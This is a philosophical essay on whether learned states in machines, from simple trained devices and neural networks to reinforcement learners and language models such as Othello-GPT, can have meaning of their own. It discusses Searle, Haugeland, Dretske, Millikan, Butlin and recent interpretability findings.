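Searle's argument about consciousness starts with a man who wants a glass of water but not a glass of H₂O, perhaps because he has never heard of H₂O. Searle says every belief and desire presents its object in a particular way, which he calls its "aspectual shape". He argues that behaviour cannot determine this shape, since anyone looking for water is also looking for H₂O. He thinks facts about neurons, described in purely neural terms, cannot determine it either.

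A man in a dreamless sleep still has beliefs and desires, though nothing is happening in his head except neural activity. Searle concludes that some of the man's neural states count as beliefs or desires only because they can cause conscious thoughts with the right aspectual shape. His connection principle holds that every state with original intentionality must be the sort of thing that could become conscious. The eye reflex does not meet this condition, and neither would any machine that learned but could not be conscious.

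The puzzle of whether a thought is about water or H₂O resembles Stich's question of whether a rat's state is about food or Rat Chow. Learning does not seem to solve it, because water and H₂O are always present together. If consciousness does solve it, Searle has found something necessary for thought that training alone does not provide.

Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, deny that a theory of content has to solve the puzzle. They were replying to Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin's objection that biological functions cannot determine the description under which a state represents its object. In Mann and Pain's example, Fred is not much affected when he reads that Mark Twain has died, but is upset when the grocer then tells him that Sam Clemens, a popular local eccentric, has died. He doesn't know that they are the same man.

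Mann and Pain adopt a solution of Millikan's, on which Fred has two internal structures that stand for the same man. The name on the books activates one, and the face in the street activates the other. His two beliefs have the same content but different effects because they involve different structures. Someone could likewise have one structure for what comes out of the tap and another for the substance in the chemistry textbook, without knowing that they stand for the same thing.

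Searle would probably say that links between internal structures are more facts of the kind he has already excluded. He excludes them because, even with a perfect science of the brain, we would have to infer from someone's neurons that they wanted water rather than H₂O. But a chemist may also have to infer from the behaviour of molecules that a substance is liquid, although liquidity is nothing more than that behaviour. The need for an inference therefore does not show that the neurons lack something consciousness has to supply.

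### Working properly and being wrong

Haugeland's objection concerns the difference between functioning properly and getting things right, which he discussed in "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998). The objection does not rely on consciousness.

An echo sounder, for example, measures the depth of the sea by timing how long a pulse of sound takes to return from the bottom. Over a dense layer of fish, it may show 30 metres when the seabed is at 200, even though it isn't broken and has timed the echo correctly. The reading is wrong about the depth of the seabed, which is what sailors want to know. But if we ignore the sailors and consider only how the sounder normally works, we could just as well say that it shows the distance to the nearest thing that returns a strong echo, which would make 30 metres correct.

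Mann and Pain describe Haugeland's example of a bird species that eats butterflies. Most of the poisonous butterflies where it lives are yellow, and the birds have evolved a mechanism that makes them avoid yellow ones. A certain pattern of red and green stripes also triggers the mechanism, although butterflies with that pattern are usually safe to eat. A single bird may be abnormal for its species, but Haugeland denied that the whole species could be mistaking stripes for yellow. On his view, the birds' reaction can mean only what normally triggers it in healthy birds, and that includes the stripes.

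Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, thought that Haugeland had gone too far. Toribio imagines leaving the house and falling because an optical illusion makes twelve steps look like ten. Nothing is wrong with Toribio's eyes or brain, but they have still misrepresented the number of steps. A healthy bird that rejects a harmless yellow butterfly makes the same kind of mistake. Toribio calls this "mindless misrepresentation" and contrasts it with the error of Joe, a trained logician. Joe knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis, but he says that St. Louis is larger than London. We can ask Joe for his reasons and tell him that he should have done better, which we can't do with the bird. Toribio thinks that theories based on function can explain the bird's mistake but have not explained Joe's.

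The trained device can make the same kind of mistake as the bird. When its owner starts ringing the bell to signal rain, the detector works perfectly, but the device finds an empty bowl. This is a mistake only if the detector's state is about food and not just about the bell. Haugeland's challenge is to explain what makes the state about food if the device's normal functioning does not.

### Standing by a result

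Sailors who doubt their echo sounder can check the depth with a weighted line. If the line reaches the bottom at 200 metres while the sounder shows 30, they know that something is wrong, because the seabed cannot be at two depths in the same place. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a discussion of Haugeland's view, explains that standards for what an object can be like make some findings incompatible with others, so several findings can "gang up" on another and show that it is mistaken. The sailors' readings are about the seabed itself because the sailors have more than one way to check the depth and will not accept conflicting figures.

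Haugeland thought this required commitment. *Authentic intentionality* (2002) starts from the claim that cognition presupposes intentionality, so anyone who thinks cognition is computation has to find intentionality in computation too. In an interview, Pagondiotis and Haugeland's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he explained what he thought computers lacked. He said that asking how anything can be about anything amounts to asking how there can be a difference between right and wrong that depends on the things themselves.

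Haugeland's example was science. A theory rules out some possible experimental results, so theory and experiment can conflict. Someone who didn't "give a damn" about such conflicts could not be a scientist. Haugeland thought that scientists have an ordinary responsibility to resolve them, and sometimes a deeper one to face the possibility that they must give up the whole theory. He was confident that computational machines could not take either kind of responsibility.

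Each empty bowl loosens the device's spring, so what happens in the world affects whether the device keeps its habit. Such feedback during learning might be enough to turn a function into a meaning. Haugeland himself said that the idea of improving a skill would make no sense if attempts could not succeed or fail in the world. But the simple device has only one sign of food, so it never has conflicting signs to sort out.

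Suppose engineers add a nose. When the bell rings and the nose detects nothing, the device goes to look, and afterwards it relies less on the detector that was wrong. If both detectors keep failing, the device drops them and learns to use other signs. It can now resolve conflicts and abandon a scheme that doesn't work, abilities that correspond roughly to the scientist's two responsibilities.

Haugeland would presumably say that the device still doesn't care whether it is right, and only does what its learning rule makes it do. He argued in the interview with Pagondiotis that people can choose whether to follow the rules they are given, whereas a computer cannot refuse to run its highest-priority program. Perhaps a person who refuses to follow a rule on grounds of conscience is just obeying a higher-priority one. Haugeland called this idea "absurd, and even vile", but didn't explain why it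 is false. It isn't clear that people can choose their most basic ways of weighing evidence either.

Mann and Pain reply that Haugeland never says what commitment consists in. It can't consist in having further representations, because then we would have to ask what makes those representations about anything. So they suggest that it may rest on functions, including functions that come from trial-and-error learning or cultural evolution. They add that a defender of teleosemantics could reject Haugeland's demand, since he sometimes assumes without argument that norms of proper functioning cannot yield norms of correctness.

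They defend Millikan's theory but allow that Dretske's may be more vulnerable, because it seems to treat content as a correlation with a function added. On Millikan's theory, what a signal is about depends on what must be true for the mechanism using it to perform its function. Turning away from a butterfly protects a bird only if the butterfly is poisonous, so the bird's signal is about poison, not yellow. The whole species is then wrong about the striped butterflies, even if Haugeland is right that the birds don't mistake stripes for yellow. By the same reasoning, the device's detector is about food, because driving to the bowl achieves something only when the bowl contains food.

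This answers the question about the birds better than it meets Haugeland's demand for commitment. Mann and Pain say only that commitment might turn out to rest on functions. To meet the demand, they would have to describe functions that together amount to commitment, and the device with a nose is perhaps a start. Haugeland has to defend his premise that no set of functions, learned or evolved, could be enough for commitment, and Mann and Pain are right that he does not argue for it.

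Haugeland also has to say how much depends on commitment. A dog does not take responsibility for its opinions, but it seems to be wrong about something when it runs to an empty bowl. Haugeland said he was after the kind of original intentionality that, so far as we know, only humans have. This leaves room for a lesser kind that dogs have too. If there is one, a learning machine could fail Haugeland's test and still have meanings that are not derived from anyone else.

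## 1986–2024: from connectionist networks to reinforcement learning

The bell-and-bowl device learned how to respond to a bell, but its makers had already given it a bell detector. A machine that formed its own detectors would be a better test of whether learning can supply meaning. In the 1980s researchers took a new interest in connectionist networks, now usually called neural networks, which could form their own detectors.

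### Hidden units

A network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives by the weight of its connection, then adds up the results. Hidden units lie between the input and the output.

A network might need hidden units between its detectors and its motor. Suppose the bowl holds food when either a bell rings or a light comes on, but not when both happen. Two detectors wired straight to the motor cannot make the device set off only when there is food. If the motor starts when its input reaches some positive threshold *t*, the bell's weight must be at least *t*, and so must the light's. Together they deliver at least 2*t*, so the device sets off when it should stay put.

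One hidden unit solves the problem if it turns on only when the bell and the light are both on. The bell and the light each have a weight of 1, the hidden unit has a weight of −2, and the motor has a threshold of 0.5. The bell or the light alone delivers 1 and starts the motor, but when both are on, the motor receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off.

An engineer could install that unit by hand, but *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described a procedure that makes this unnecessary. It compares the network's output with the correct one and works backwards to find how each hidden unit contributed to the error. Suppose the bell and the light are both on and the motor's input should be 0.6 lower. For a hidden unit whose weight to the motor is −2, the calculation is −0.6 × −2 = 1.2. The positive result means that more activity in this unit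 would have reduced the error, so training strengthens its connections from the bell and the light. For a hidden unit with a weight of 0.5, the result is −0.3, so training weakens its connections. (The full rule also allows for how steeply each unit responds.) After many small corrections, a hidden unit may come to respond to the bell and light together without anyone having designed it to.

Rumelhart and his colleagues wrote that hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain". If that is literally true, it seems to answer Searle. He had said that a computer's meanings exist only in the minds of its programmers and users, but no programmer decides what a hidden unit responds to. Law (1994), in *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence*, notes that networks often find features that people would not have thought of. Training also looks like recruitment,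 since a unit gains influence because of what its activity correlates with.

Dretske mentioned connectionist learning in *Explaining Behavior*. But in 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because genuine intelligence has to come from learning and whatever comes from learning isn't artificial. His argument still allows an artefact to become intelligent, as long as its makers did not install the intelligence.

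Still, a unit doesn't necessarily mean anything just because no programmer chose its role. In many early networks, researchers encoded the input using a code they had devised. In one well-known experiment, the input pattern encoded the root of an English verb and the output pattern encoded its past tense. The units of such a network correspond to verbs only under the researchers' code, so the network has at most learned how one set of marks corresponds to another.

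### Searle's gymnasium

Searle thought that connectionist networks changed nothing. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he replaced the Chinese room with a Chinese gym, a hall full of English speakers who do the work of a network's units and connections. Copeland adds, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, that the people pass each other green tokens for excitation and red ones for inhibition. Each has a list of how many to give to whom, and they change their lists during training as a trainer shouts instructions. Searle points out that nobody in the gym speaks Chinese. He accepts that "with appropriate adjustments" the whole system could answer questions in Chinese correctly, but says it has no way to learn what any Chinese word means.

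Searle (1990) imagined a gym full of people who simulate a neural network that processes Chinese, though none of them understands the language. Churchland and Churchland (1990) replied in *Could a Machine Think?* that no neuron understands English either, though a whole brain does. They also calculated that simulating a whole brain this way would take 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 earths. Our sense that a gym full of people could not understand anything is therefore a poor guide to what a system that large could do.

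Searle also argued that one man could carry out any computation a network performs, only more slowly, and would still understand no Chinese. Copeland replies with a point Searle himself often makes, that a simulation can lack what the original has, just as a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. If so, we can't infer from the man's failure to understand Chinese that the network he simulates also fails to understand it.

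Searle (1993), in *The Failures of Computationalism*, restated the case as a trilemma:

- If we define a network by what it computes, the Chinese room refutes it.
- If we define it by its formal pattern, whatever it is made of, the gym refutes it.
- If we define it by physical features such as voltages, we are doing neurobiology and have stopped talking about computation.

All three options describe the network as it is now, but on a theory like Dretske's, content depends on how the network came to be that way, which Searle's phrase "appropriate adjustments" leaves out. Two gyms could have identical lists with different histories. In the first, somebody drew the numbers from a hat, and by sheer luck they work. In the second, a camera has shown the gym thousands of meals, and a trainer has corrected the lists whenever the gym produced the symbol for "hamburger" in response to the wrong meal.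 The gyms have the same computation, formal pattern and physical make-up, but hamburgers helped to set the lists only in the second.

The history also bears on Searle's argument that symbols have no meaning of their own because there is no limit to how people can interpret them. He imagined getting bored in the Chinese room and reading the symbols as chess moves, while someone at the window read them as stock-market predictions. Anyone could read the second gym's tokens as chess moves too, but no chess game had any part in setting its lists. This history rules out most readings, though it may not settle whether a token means hamburgers or round brown things.

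Searle's gym has no camera, however, and Law agrees with him that a gym cut off from the world understands nothing. If the gym was trained only on Chinese texts, its lists were shaped by how Chinese characters go together, and it is hard to see how its states could be about food. The same difficulty arises for language models.

Searle would say that a camera only delivers more symbols, and that a trained Chinese gym has functions only for people who care what it does. The gym adds little to those arguments except a vivid appeal to consciousness. In 1993 Searle imagined messenger boys playing the brain chemicals that cocaine affects and wicked witches playing the cocaine, and asked whether the gym would feel high. Presumably it wouldn't, but Dretske never meant his account of content to show that a system with content feels anything.

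### Grounding symbols in detectors

The psychologist Stevan Harnad accepted the Chinese room argument but thought networks could help with the problem it raised. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) compares a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Harnad proposed connecting some symbols to the world through a network that learns from sensory images paired with names. The network might learn which features distinguish horses from everything else, and which distinguish stripes. The system could then define "zebra" using the symbols "horse" and "stripes", and recognise a zebra without having seen one before.

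Harnad did not think that the detectors meant anything on their own. He argued that producing "horse" whenever a horse appears is not yet saying that this is a horse, because saying so requires names that combine into propositions. His *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (1993) adds that even a fully grounded robot might lack meanings of its own. In his reply to Searle that year, Harnad wondered whether grounded meaning was only a "stronger" form of derived meaning, and held that only minds have the original kind. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that his proposal does not solve the original grounding problem.

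Harnad is right that a reliable response is not a statement. But a rat has no grammar, and its internal state can apparently still be wrong about a light, so combining names may be necessary for language but not for intentionality.

### Butlin on classifiers and agents

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) asked what Dretske's theory implies about modern networks. He was interested in agency, which Dretske had explained together with content because he thought of action as behaviour governed by thought. On Butlin's reading, an output counts as an action if it results from recruitment, as when a bird learns to eat red pellets.

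Butlin argues that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that assigns probabilities to 1,000 categories, also meets this condition. Its training is supervised: after each picture, it receives the correct label and adjusts its weights to fit. If a pattern of activity goes with pictures of pandas, training tends to preserve the weights that make that pattern produce the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore counts as an agent on Dretske's theory. Butlin takes this as a reason to revise the theory, because AlexNet classifies pictures but pursues no goal.

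He found the missing element in reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a numerical reward instead of the correct answer. Its outputs also affect what it encounters next, so an action that earns nothing now may be worth taking for what it makes possible. One common method, Q-learning, stores an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After every action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

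R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the old estimate for the action just taken, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

The bell-and-bowl device illustrates this if a closed door is placed between it and the bowl. Pressing a switch opens the door but earns nothing, and going on to the bowl earns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, both estimates start at 0, and each changes by half its error. On the first run, the estimate for the switch stays at 0 and the estimate for the bowl rises to 0.5. On the second run, the error for the switch is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its estimate rises to 0.225. With more runs it approaches 0.9, even though pressing the switch itself earns nothing.

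On Butlin's revised account, an agent's outputs must result from learning that is sensitive to their instrumental value, meaning what they contribute to success over a whole series of interactions. He applied the test to several kinds of system:

| System | How it selects outputs | Agent? |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Learns from correct labels | No |
| DQN, which plays Atari games | Learns by Q-learning from the game score | Yes |
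| R-Max | Learns a model of its environment and looks several steps ahead | Yes |
| Planner | Looks ahead using a model that a programmer supplied | No, because it doesn't learn |
| "Bandit" learner | Learns which of several options pays best | No, because its choices don't change its situation |
| Mimic | Learns by supervision to copy a reinforcement learner | No |

The mimic is the most revealing case because it may behave exactly like the agent it copies. Butlin says that instrumental value explains the mimic's outputs only through the origin of its training data. The mimic presses the switch because the original agent did, and the original did so because pressing led to food. Like Dretske, Butlin makes agency depend on history, so a reinforcement learner is still an agent after its engineers switch off further learning. He also denied agency to language models trained only to predict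 the next word.

In "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2024), Butlin distinguished forms of agency and argued that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form. He also argued that learners that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

Recent papers disagree about what makes a system an agent. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, also treats reinforcement learning as the basis of agency in artificial systems, and asks whether such an agent could deserve blame. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a different test, whether a system can model what would happen if it acted in various ways. R-Max would pass, but DQN apparently would not, since it stores the values of actions but no model of their outcomes. Butlin's planner might pass without having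 learned anything. This may be a good test of agency, but it can't help explain original intentionality, because a model of outcomes is already about those outcomes.

### Does aboutness need agency?

Butlin writes that his 2022 paper is "not concerned with representations", so his objection to Dretske leaves open whether AlexNet's states are about anything. His comparison with the heart suggests that they could be. A heart has a function but pursues no goals, and he accepts that training gives functions to features of a network. If a function of the right kind is enough for content, AlexNet's "panda" pattern can misrepresent pandas even though AlexNet is not an agent.

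Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) develops a theory of this kind, in which learning from feedback is one source of the functions on which representation depends. It largely sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, and tries to explain simpler representations, like those that keep us upright as we walk. One could therefore accept recruitment as an account of simple content but not of agency. Dretske thought of beliefs as maps by which we steer, and a classifier doesn't steer anything, so if AlexNet has content of its own, it is probably not the content of a belief.

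### Dogs, labels and fur

Whether a classifier's content is its own also depends on what that content is. Suppose engineers train a classifier on 1,000 photographs, and one of its hidden units activates whenever a picture contains a furry texture.

| Pictures | Number | Unit on? | Dog present? | Labelled "dog"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furry dogs | 460 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hairless dogs | 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
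| Wolves that labellers took for dogs | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dogs that labellers took for wolves | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Furry rugs | 30 | Yes | No | No |
| Everything else | 470 | No | No | No |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the unit's connection to the answer "dog" gains one point when the unit is on and the label is "dog", and loses one when the unit is on and the label is something else. The unit was on for 510 pictures, of which 470 showed dogs and 470 were labelled "dog", so the connection ends with 470 − 40 = 430 points. We can't tell from these counts whether the dogs or the labels mattered, but we can find out by shuffling the labels and leaving the pictures unchanged. On average, about 250 of the 510 pictures would then have the label "dog", and the connection would end at about 250 − 260 = −10 points.

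Training strengthened the unit because the texture was correlated with the label. They were correlated because most of these pictures showed dogs, which usually have fur and which people can recognise. The unit could therefore be about the texture, the label or dogs.

The first possible content is texture. On Dretske's strict definition, the unit indicates only this one of the three, because in 40 pictures it activates without a dog or without the label. If the unit represents texture, its response to the rugs is correct. As with the network that responded to blue felt, this content isn't derived from the engineers, but it also isn't a thought about dogs.

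If the unit is instead about the label "dog", it is correct when it responds to wolves that the labellers mistook for dogs. The word "dog" has derived meaning, but a state that predicts where the word will appear could still have original meaning, because a state can be about people's words without getting its meaning from them. For example, a new waiter can learn which customers the manager calls "regulars".

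If the unit is about dogs, it is wrong about both the rugs and the wolves, as the engineers would hope. The objection that its meaning is borrowed is strongest here, because dogs affected the weights only through people who recognised them. The thermostat's wiring also depended on somebody's knowledge, but its engineer knew what the metal strip indicated, whereas the labellers knew about dogs and nothing about the unit. The classifier falls between the thermostat and the rat, and Dretske's account leaves open how much human knowledge the causal chain can contain before the meaning becomes derived.

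The same unit could be part of a robot that plays with dogs in a park. The robot can whistle or throw a ball, and it receives a reward only when something brings the ball back. Dogs come when it whistles and fetch what it throws, but rugs do neither. The unit gains control over throwing because furry things often return the ball, and nobody has to label anything. Whistling earns no reward itself, but it brings dogs within range, so Q-learning raises its value too. The robot is therefore an agent by Butlin's test. If it throws the ball to a rug, the ball doesn't come back, regardless of how people label the rug.

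Harnad described a similar learner, a forager who learns to tell mushrooms from toadstools by getting sick or going hungry. He observed that features that work in one territory may be "false friends" in another, so the forager then has to revise them. If the robot moved to a park full of alpacas and learned to stop relying on fur, it would be more natural to say that its throwing had been aimed at dogs all along, or at least at animals that fetch. The rewards don't determine which, just as the rat's training didn't determine whether its state was about food or Rat Chow.

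The robot learns without labellers because of where its reward comes from, not because it is an agent. If an animal or a rug were always within range and the robot only had to choose whether to throw, it would be much like Butlin's bandit learner and would not count as an agent, but still only dogs would return the ball. Conversely, engineers can reward an agent for whatever human judges approve of, as they did when they used reinforcement learning to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and people's opinions then shape its states. Butlin's distinction helps to decide whether a machine acts, but whose meaning its states have depends more on whether the feedback came from the things themselves or from people's judgements about them.

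## 2022–2026: what the states of language models are about

The robot in the park could throw a ball to a rug and learn that rugs don't fetch. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT learns mostly from text, so it seems to have no contact with dogs, rugs or balls. Philosophers disagree about whether its learned states could be about such things, only about words, or about nothing except through the people who read its output.

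A language model divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The network's layers then adjust each vector based on the tokens before it, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The model uses the adjusted vectors to calculate a probability for every possible next token. During pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a procedure compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text and changes the network's weights to make that token likelier. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) uses the opening of *Anna Karenina* as an example. After "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", training raises the probability of "way".

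### The pellets and the diary

A made-up case shows how the three answers differ. Suppose the owner of the bell-and-bowl device puts pellets in the bowl each morning and writes the number in a diary. The device eats one pellet per trip and stops for the day when it finds the bowl empty. After each trip, the owner writes "food" or "none". With two pellets, the day's entry is "two food food none", and with four it is "four food food food food none". To predict the diary's next word, a network needs an internal state that starts at the day's number and falls by one at each "food".

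That state correlates with the number of pellets left in the bowl, but also with the day's number in the diary minus the number of times "food" has been written since. So it might be about the bowl or the diary, or it might be about neither until somebody who knows the diary interprets it.

When the diary doesn't match the bowl, training fits the network to the diary. If the owner thought of the last pellet as crumbs and never recorded it, the entry for two pellets would be "two food none none". Training would then teach the network to predict "none" while a pellet was still in the bowl. In a rat, the pellet itself strengthens the habit, rather than a report of it. But the difference isn't absolute, since rats will also work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but doesn't feed them.

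### The octopus and its readers

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two castaways on separate islands who exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. The octopus has never seen a coconut, and its signals about coconuts seem to mean something only to the castaways.

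Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and supposes instead that the castaways never notice that the octopus has replaced one of them. The thought experiment then resembles Searle's Chinese room, as an argument that something is missing even when the answers are perfect. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models as circumventing the symbol grounding problem, and stresses that everything they train on began as human-made content. If so, they may do well by exploiting the meanings people have already put into the text, without having any of their own.

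Haugeland's arithmetic machine showed that readers can't give just any meaning to a model's states. But a reading that fits doesn't establish that the network's state is about pellets regardless of who reads it. That claim needs a further reason, which theories of learned function are meant to provide.

### Are the states about words?

Those theories can also support the view that the states are only about words. In "Sharing Our Concepts with Machines" (2021), Butlin argued that language models perform only linguistic tasks and so cannot represent the objects that language describes. He was more hopeful about chatbots, which might perform tasks that concern other things. Grindrod reports in "Large language models and linguistic intentionality" (2024) that Butlin has since modified his position.

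In "Teleosemantics for Neural Word Embeddings", the philosopher Fintan Mallory argues that embeddings, the vectors that represent words, are about the contexts in which those words appear. This is plausible for the oldest kind of word vector. The vector for "dog" was a list of how often the word occurred near "bark", near "bone" and so on. If such a list gives a high number for "piano", it is wrong about how people use the word "dog", regardless of the facts about dogs. Modern networks learn their vectors by predicting words, but training still corrects them against the surrounding text.

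If Mallory is right, Searle's general charge fails even though the model has no thoughts about dogs. A word's contexts exist whether or not anybody examines them, and a state that has acquired the function of tracking them through learning doesn't need anyone to interpret it.

The best objection is that a function can concern the means to an end as well as the end. Natural selection preserved hearts because animals with them left more offspring, yet the function of hearts is to pump blood. Training likewise preserves a state because it improves prediction, but the state's function may be to track whatever makes the prediction possible. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model predicting the words of a physics textbook would do better with some grasp of physics. A state could come to be about the world in this way, but as the diary example shows, the same state may be tracking a pattern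 in the text just as closely.

### Grounding through other people

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which first appeared in 2023, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that some states of language models are about the world. They think much of the debate confuses different kinds of grounding. A word may be connected to sensory images, to other words, to what two speakers have agreed they mean, or to entries in a database. These all connect one representation to another, without explaining how any representation comes to be about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, can solve this problem.

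The final version, which *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* published in February 2026, sets two conditions for it. A state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. The conditions resemble Dretske's, except that they allow the information to arrive through other people.

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend this allowance with the example of enriched uranium. Most people have never been near any but can think about it because they have heard or read about it. On their view, language models are one more link in the chain. A critic can reply that all these people, like Helen Keller, also have some direct contact with the world. A text-trained model has none, so the example shows that people can think about something through a long chain, but not that a thinker can do so without any direct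 contact with the world.

Adding a camera might not help. An early version of the paper described a hypothetical network that trains on recordings of everything many people see, hear, feel and do, and learns to predict the next moment of the recording. Its data would be far richer than text, but training would still compare its predictions only with more of the recording. This suggests that the problem may not be specific to text.

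Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training also meets the second condition. Natural selection keeps traits that help organisms survive, and training keeps weights that reduce prediction error. They acknowledge that mutations are random while training changes the weights in a direction that lowers the error, but they don't think the difference matters. It wouldn't matter on Dretske's account, since animals don't learn by random mutation either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that a theory based only on biological evolution will have difficulty accounting for language models, whereas Shea's theory can include them because it allows functions to come from other sources.

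*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside the question of understanding. If they are right about grounding, it achieves a good deal, because a model's state could be wrong about uranium even if nobody ever interpreted it. Searle denied that computers could have such states, but their existence would not refute his claim that computers understand nothing.

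### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence comes from a board game. In Othello, two players take turns to place discs on a board of 64 squares. A player's disc must trap at least one of the opponent's, which then changes colour, so the legal moves depend on the whole position. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They told it nothing about the rules or the board. Goldstein and Levinstein describe what happened next:

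1. The researchers trained a probe, a separate small network, to look at Othello-GPT's internal activity and classify each square as black, white or blank. It was wrong about 1.7% of the time, or roughly one square per board.
2. They then changed the activity that the probe had identified, as if a disc had changed colour, and let the model continue. Its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, and some of them were illegal on the real one.
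3. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. The researchers left all the games that began with one of these out of the training data, and the model did just as well on them.

The second step answers a serious objection to the first, that the activity might only have preserved the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from those moves. If so, editing the supposed board should not have changed the model's moves in the right way. The third step makes it unlikely that the model had simply memorised games.

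Later work by Neel Nanda and others changed the description of what the model had learned. *The Vector Grounding Problem* reports that the model encodes a disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and that flipping a disc from one to the other changes the model's predictions accordingly. The first probe had classified discs as black or white because people describe the board that way, but a probe can succeed with one set of categories even if the model uses another.

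The experiments show that the state carries information about the position and that the model uses it. They don't by themselves show that the state is there *because* it carries that information. A programmer could have installed the same activity, just as she could have typed 0.8 into the bell-and-bowl device. The fact that the network was trained makes it far more likely that the state is there because of the information it carries. Researchers could test this by training identical networks on lists with the moves in random order, where the position would be useless for prediction. If no such state formed, the position's usefulness for prediction would help to explain why the state formed in Othello-GPT.

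In another experiment, Nanda and colleagues tracked a network as it learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. It first memorised the examples, scoring 100% on them and poorly on new ones. Over thousands of passes through the data, it developed a general method and then lost the memorised answers. This is closer to the evidence that Dretske's account needs, because it shows one way of producing answers replacing another during training.

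Neither experiment settles whether a model's states are about the world or about text. Li and colleagues generated millions of games with a program that picked legal moves at random, so no physical discs or boards were involved, and the position follows entirely from the list of moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a game has a world of its own, with pieces and positions that aren't parts of language. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, and note that Othello's rules are essentially a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others. Othello also has no equivalent of the mouse in the diary, which could steal a pellet and make the bowl differ from what the text implied.

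### Dallas, Texas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, examines how a general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin". The researchers found internal features that correspond to Texas, which, unlike an Othello position, exists independently of any text. When they replaced these features with ones that correspond to California, the model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

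The experiment is like changing the colour of a disc, but in a model that people used for everyday work. Something inside the model links "Dallas" to "Austin", and changing it makes the model give the answer that would be right for another state. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had already found that a simple probe could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the Llama-2 models. Such models therefore contain something like a map that nobody built into them.

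But language models learn where cities are from text. If every book and website put Dallas in Oklahoma, a model would presumably put it there too, so one could argue that its state is only about what people write. Yet a child who had read the same books would also put Dallas in Oklahoma, and we would say the child was wrong about Dallas itself, because the child has learned to use a name that other people use for the city. Perhaps a language model has learned to do this too.

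### The language before the mind

Grindrod thinks philosophers should start there. He doubts that pre-training gives a model meaningful mental states, but argues that the model's sentences can still mean something. An ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand has not said anything about Nero. Grindrod uses two theories of public language to ask whether a language model is like the ant or like an ordinary speaker.

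The first comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished between producers and consumers of a name. Aristotle's friends were producers, since they met him and could add to what people associated with his name. Everyone today is a consumer of the name, relying on information that others passed on. Grindrod holds that language models are consumers of every name they use. This explains how a model could refer to Aristotle and why its position differs from ours, since people are producers of at least some names.

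The second is Millikan's theory of language, which holds that words survive because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. A word token gets its meaning from the line of earlier uses it belongs to, even if no thought accompanies it. The ant's marks resemble a sentence by coincidence, whereas a model produces "Rome" because of how people have used the word.

The best objection is that this view may attribute meaning too easily. A station loudspeaker plays the word "Rome" because of how people have used it, but doesn't mean anything by it. Grindrod can reply that someone chose the loudspeaker's announcement, while the model selects its own words after an extensive analysis of how people use them. He admits that this analysis makes the model's case unlike a human speaker's. Even if the reply works, it shows only that the model's words have meaning. The states that produced them could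 still be about nothing, which is compatible with Grindrod's description of models as "parasitic on human language users, as all consumers are".

### Meaning from relations

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, start from the internal states and argue that these need less contact with the world to have meaning than the octopus thought experiment suggests. On their view, a concept's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, the way it relates to other concepts. Postage stamps could be made of glass, too small to see, or bigger than a house, so no list of actual stamps settles what the word means. We recognise a stamp by its relation to payment, letters and delivery. Likewise, most people who know that force equals mass times acceleration can't say much about what these quantities ultimately are, yet the equation still means something to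 them.

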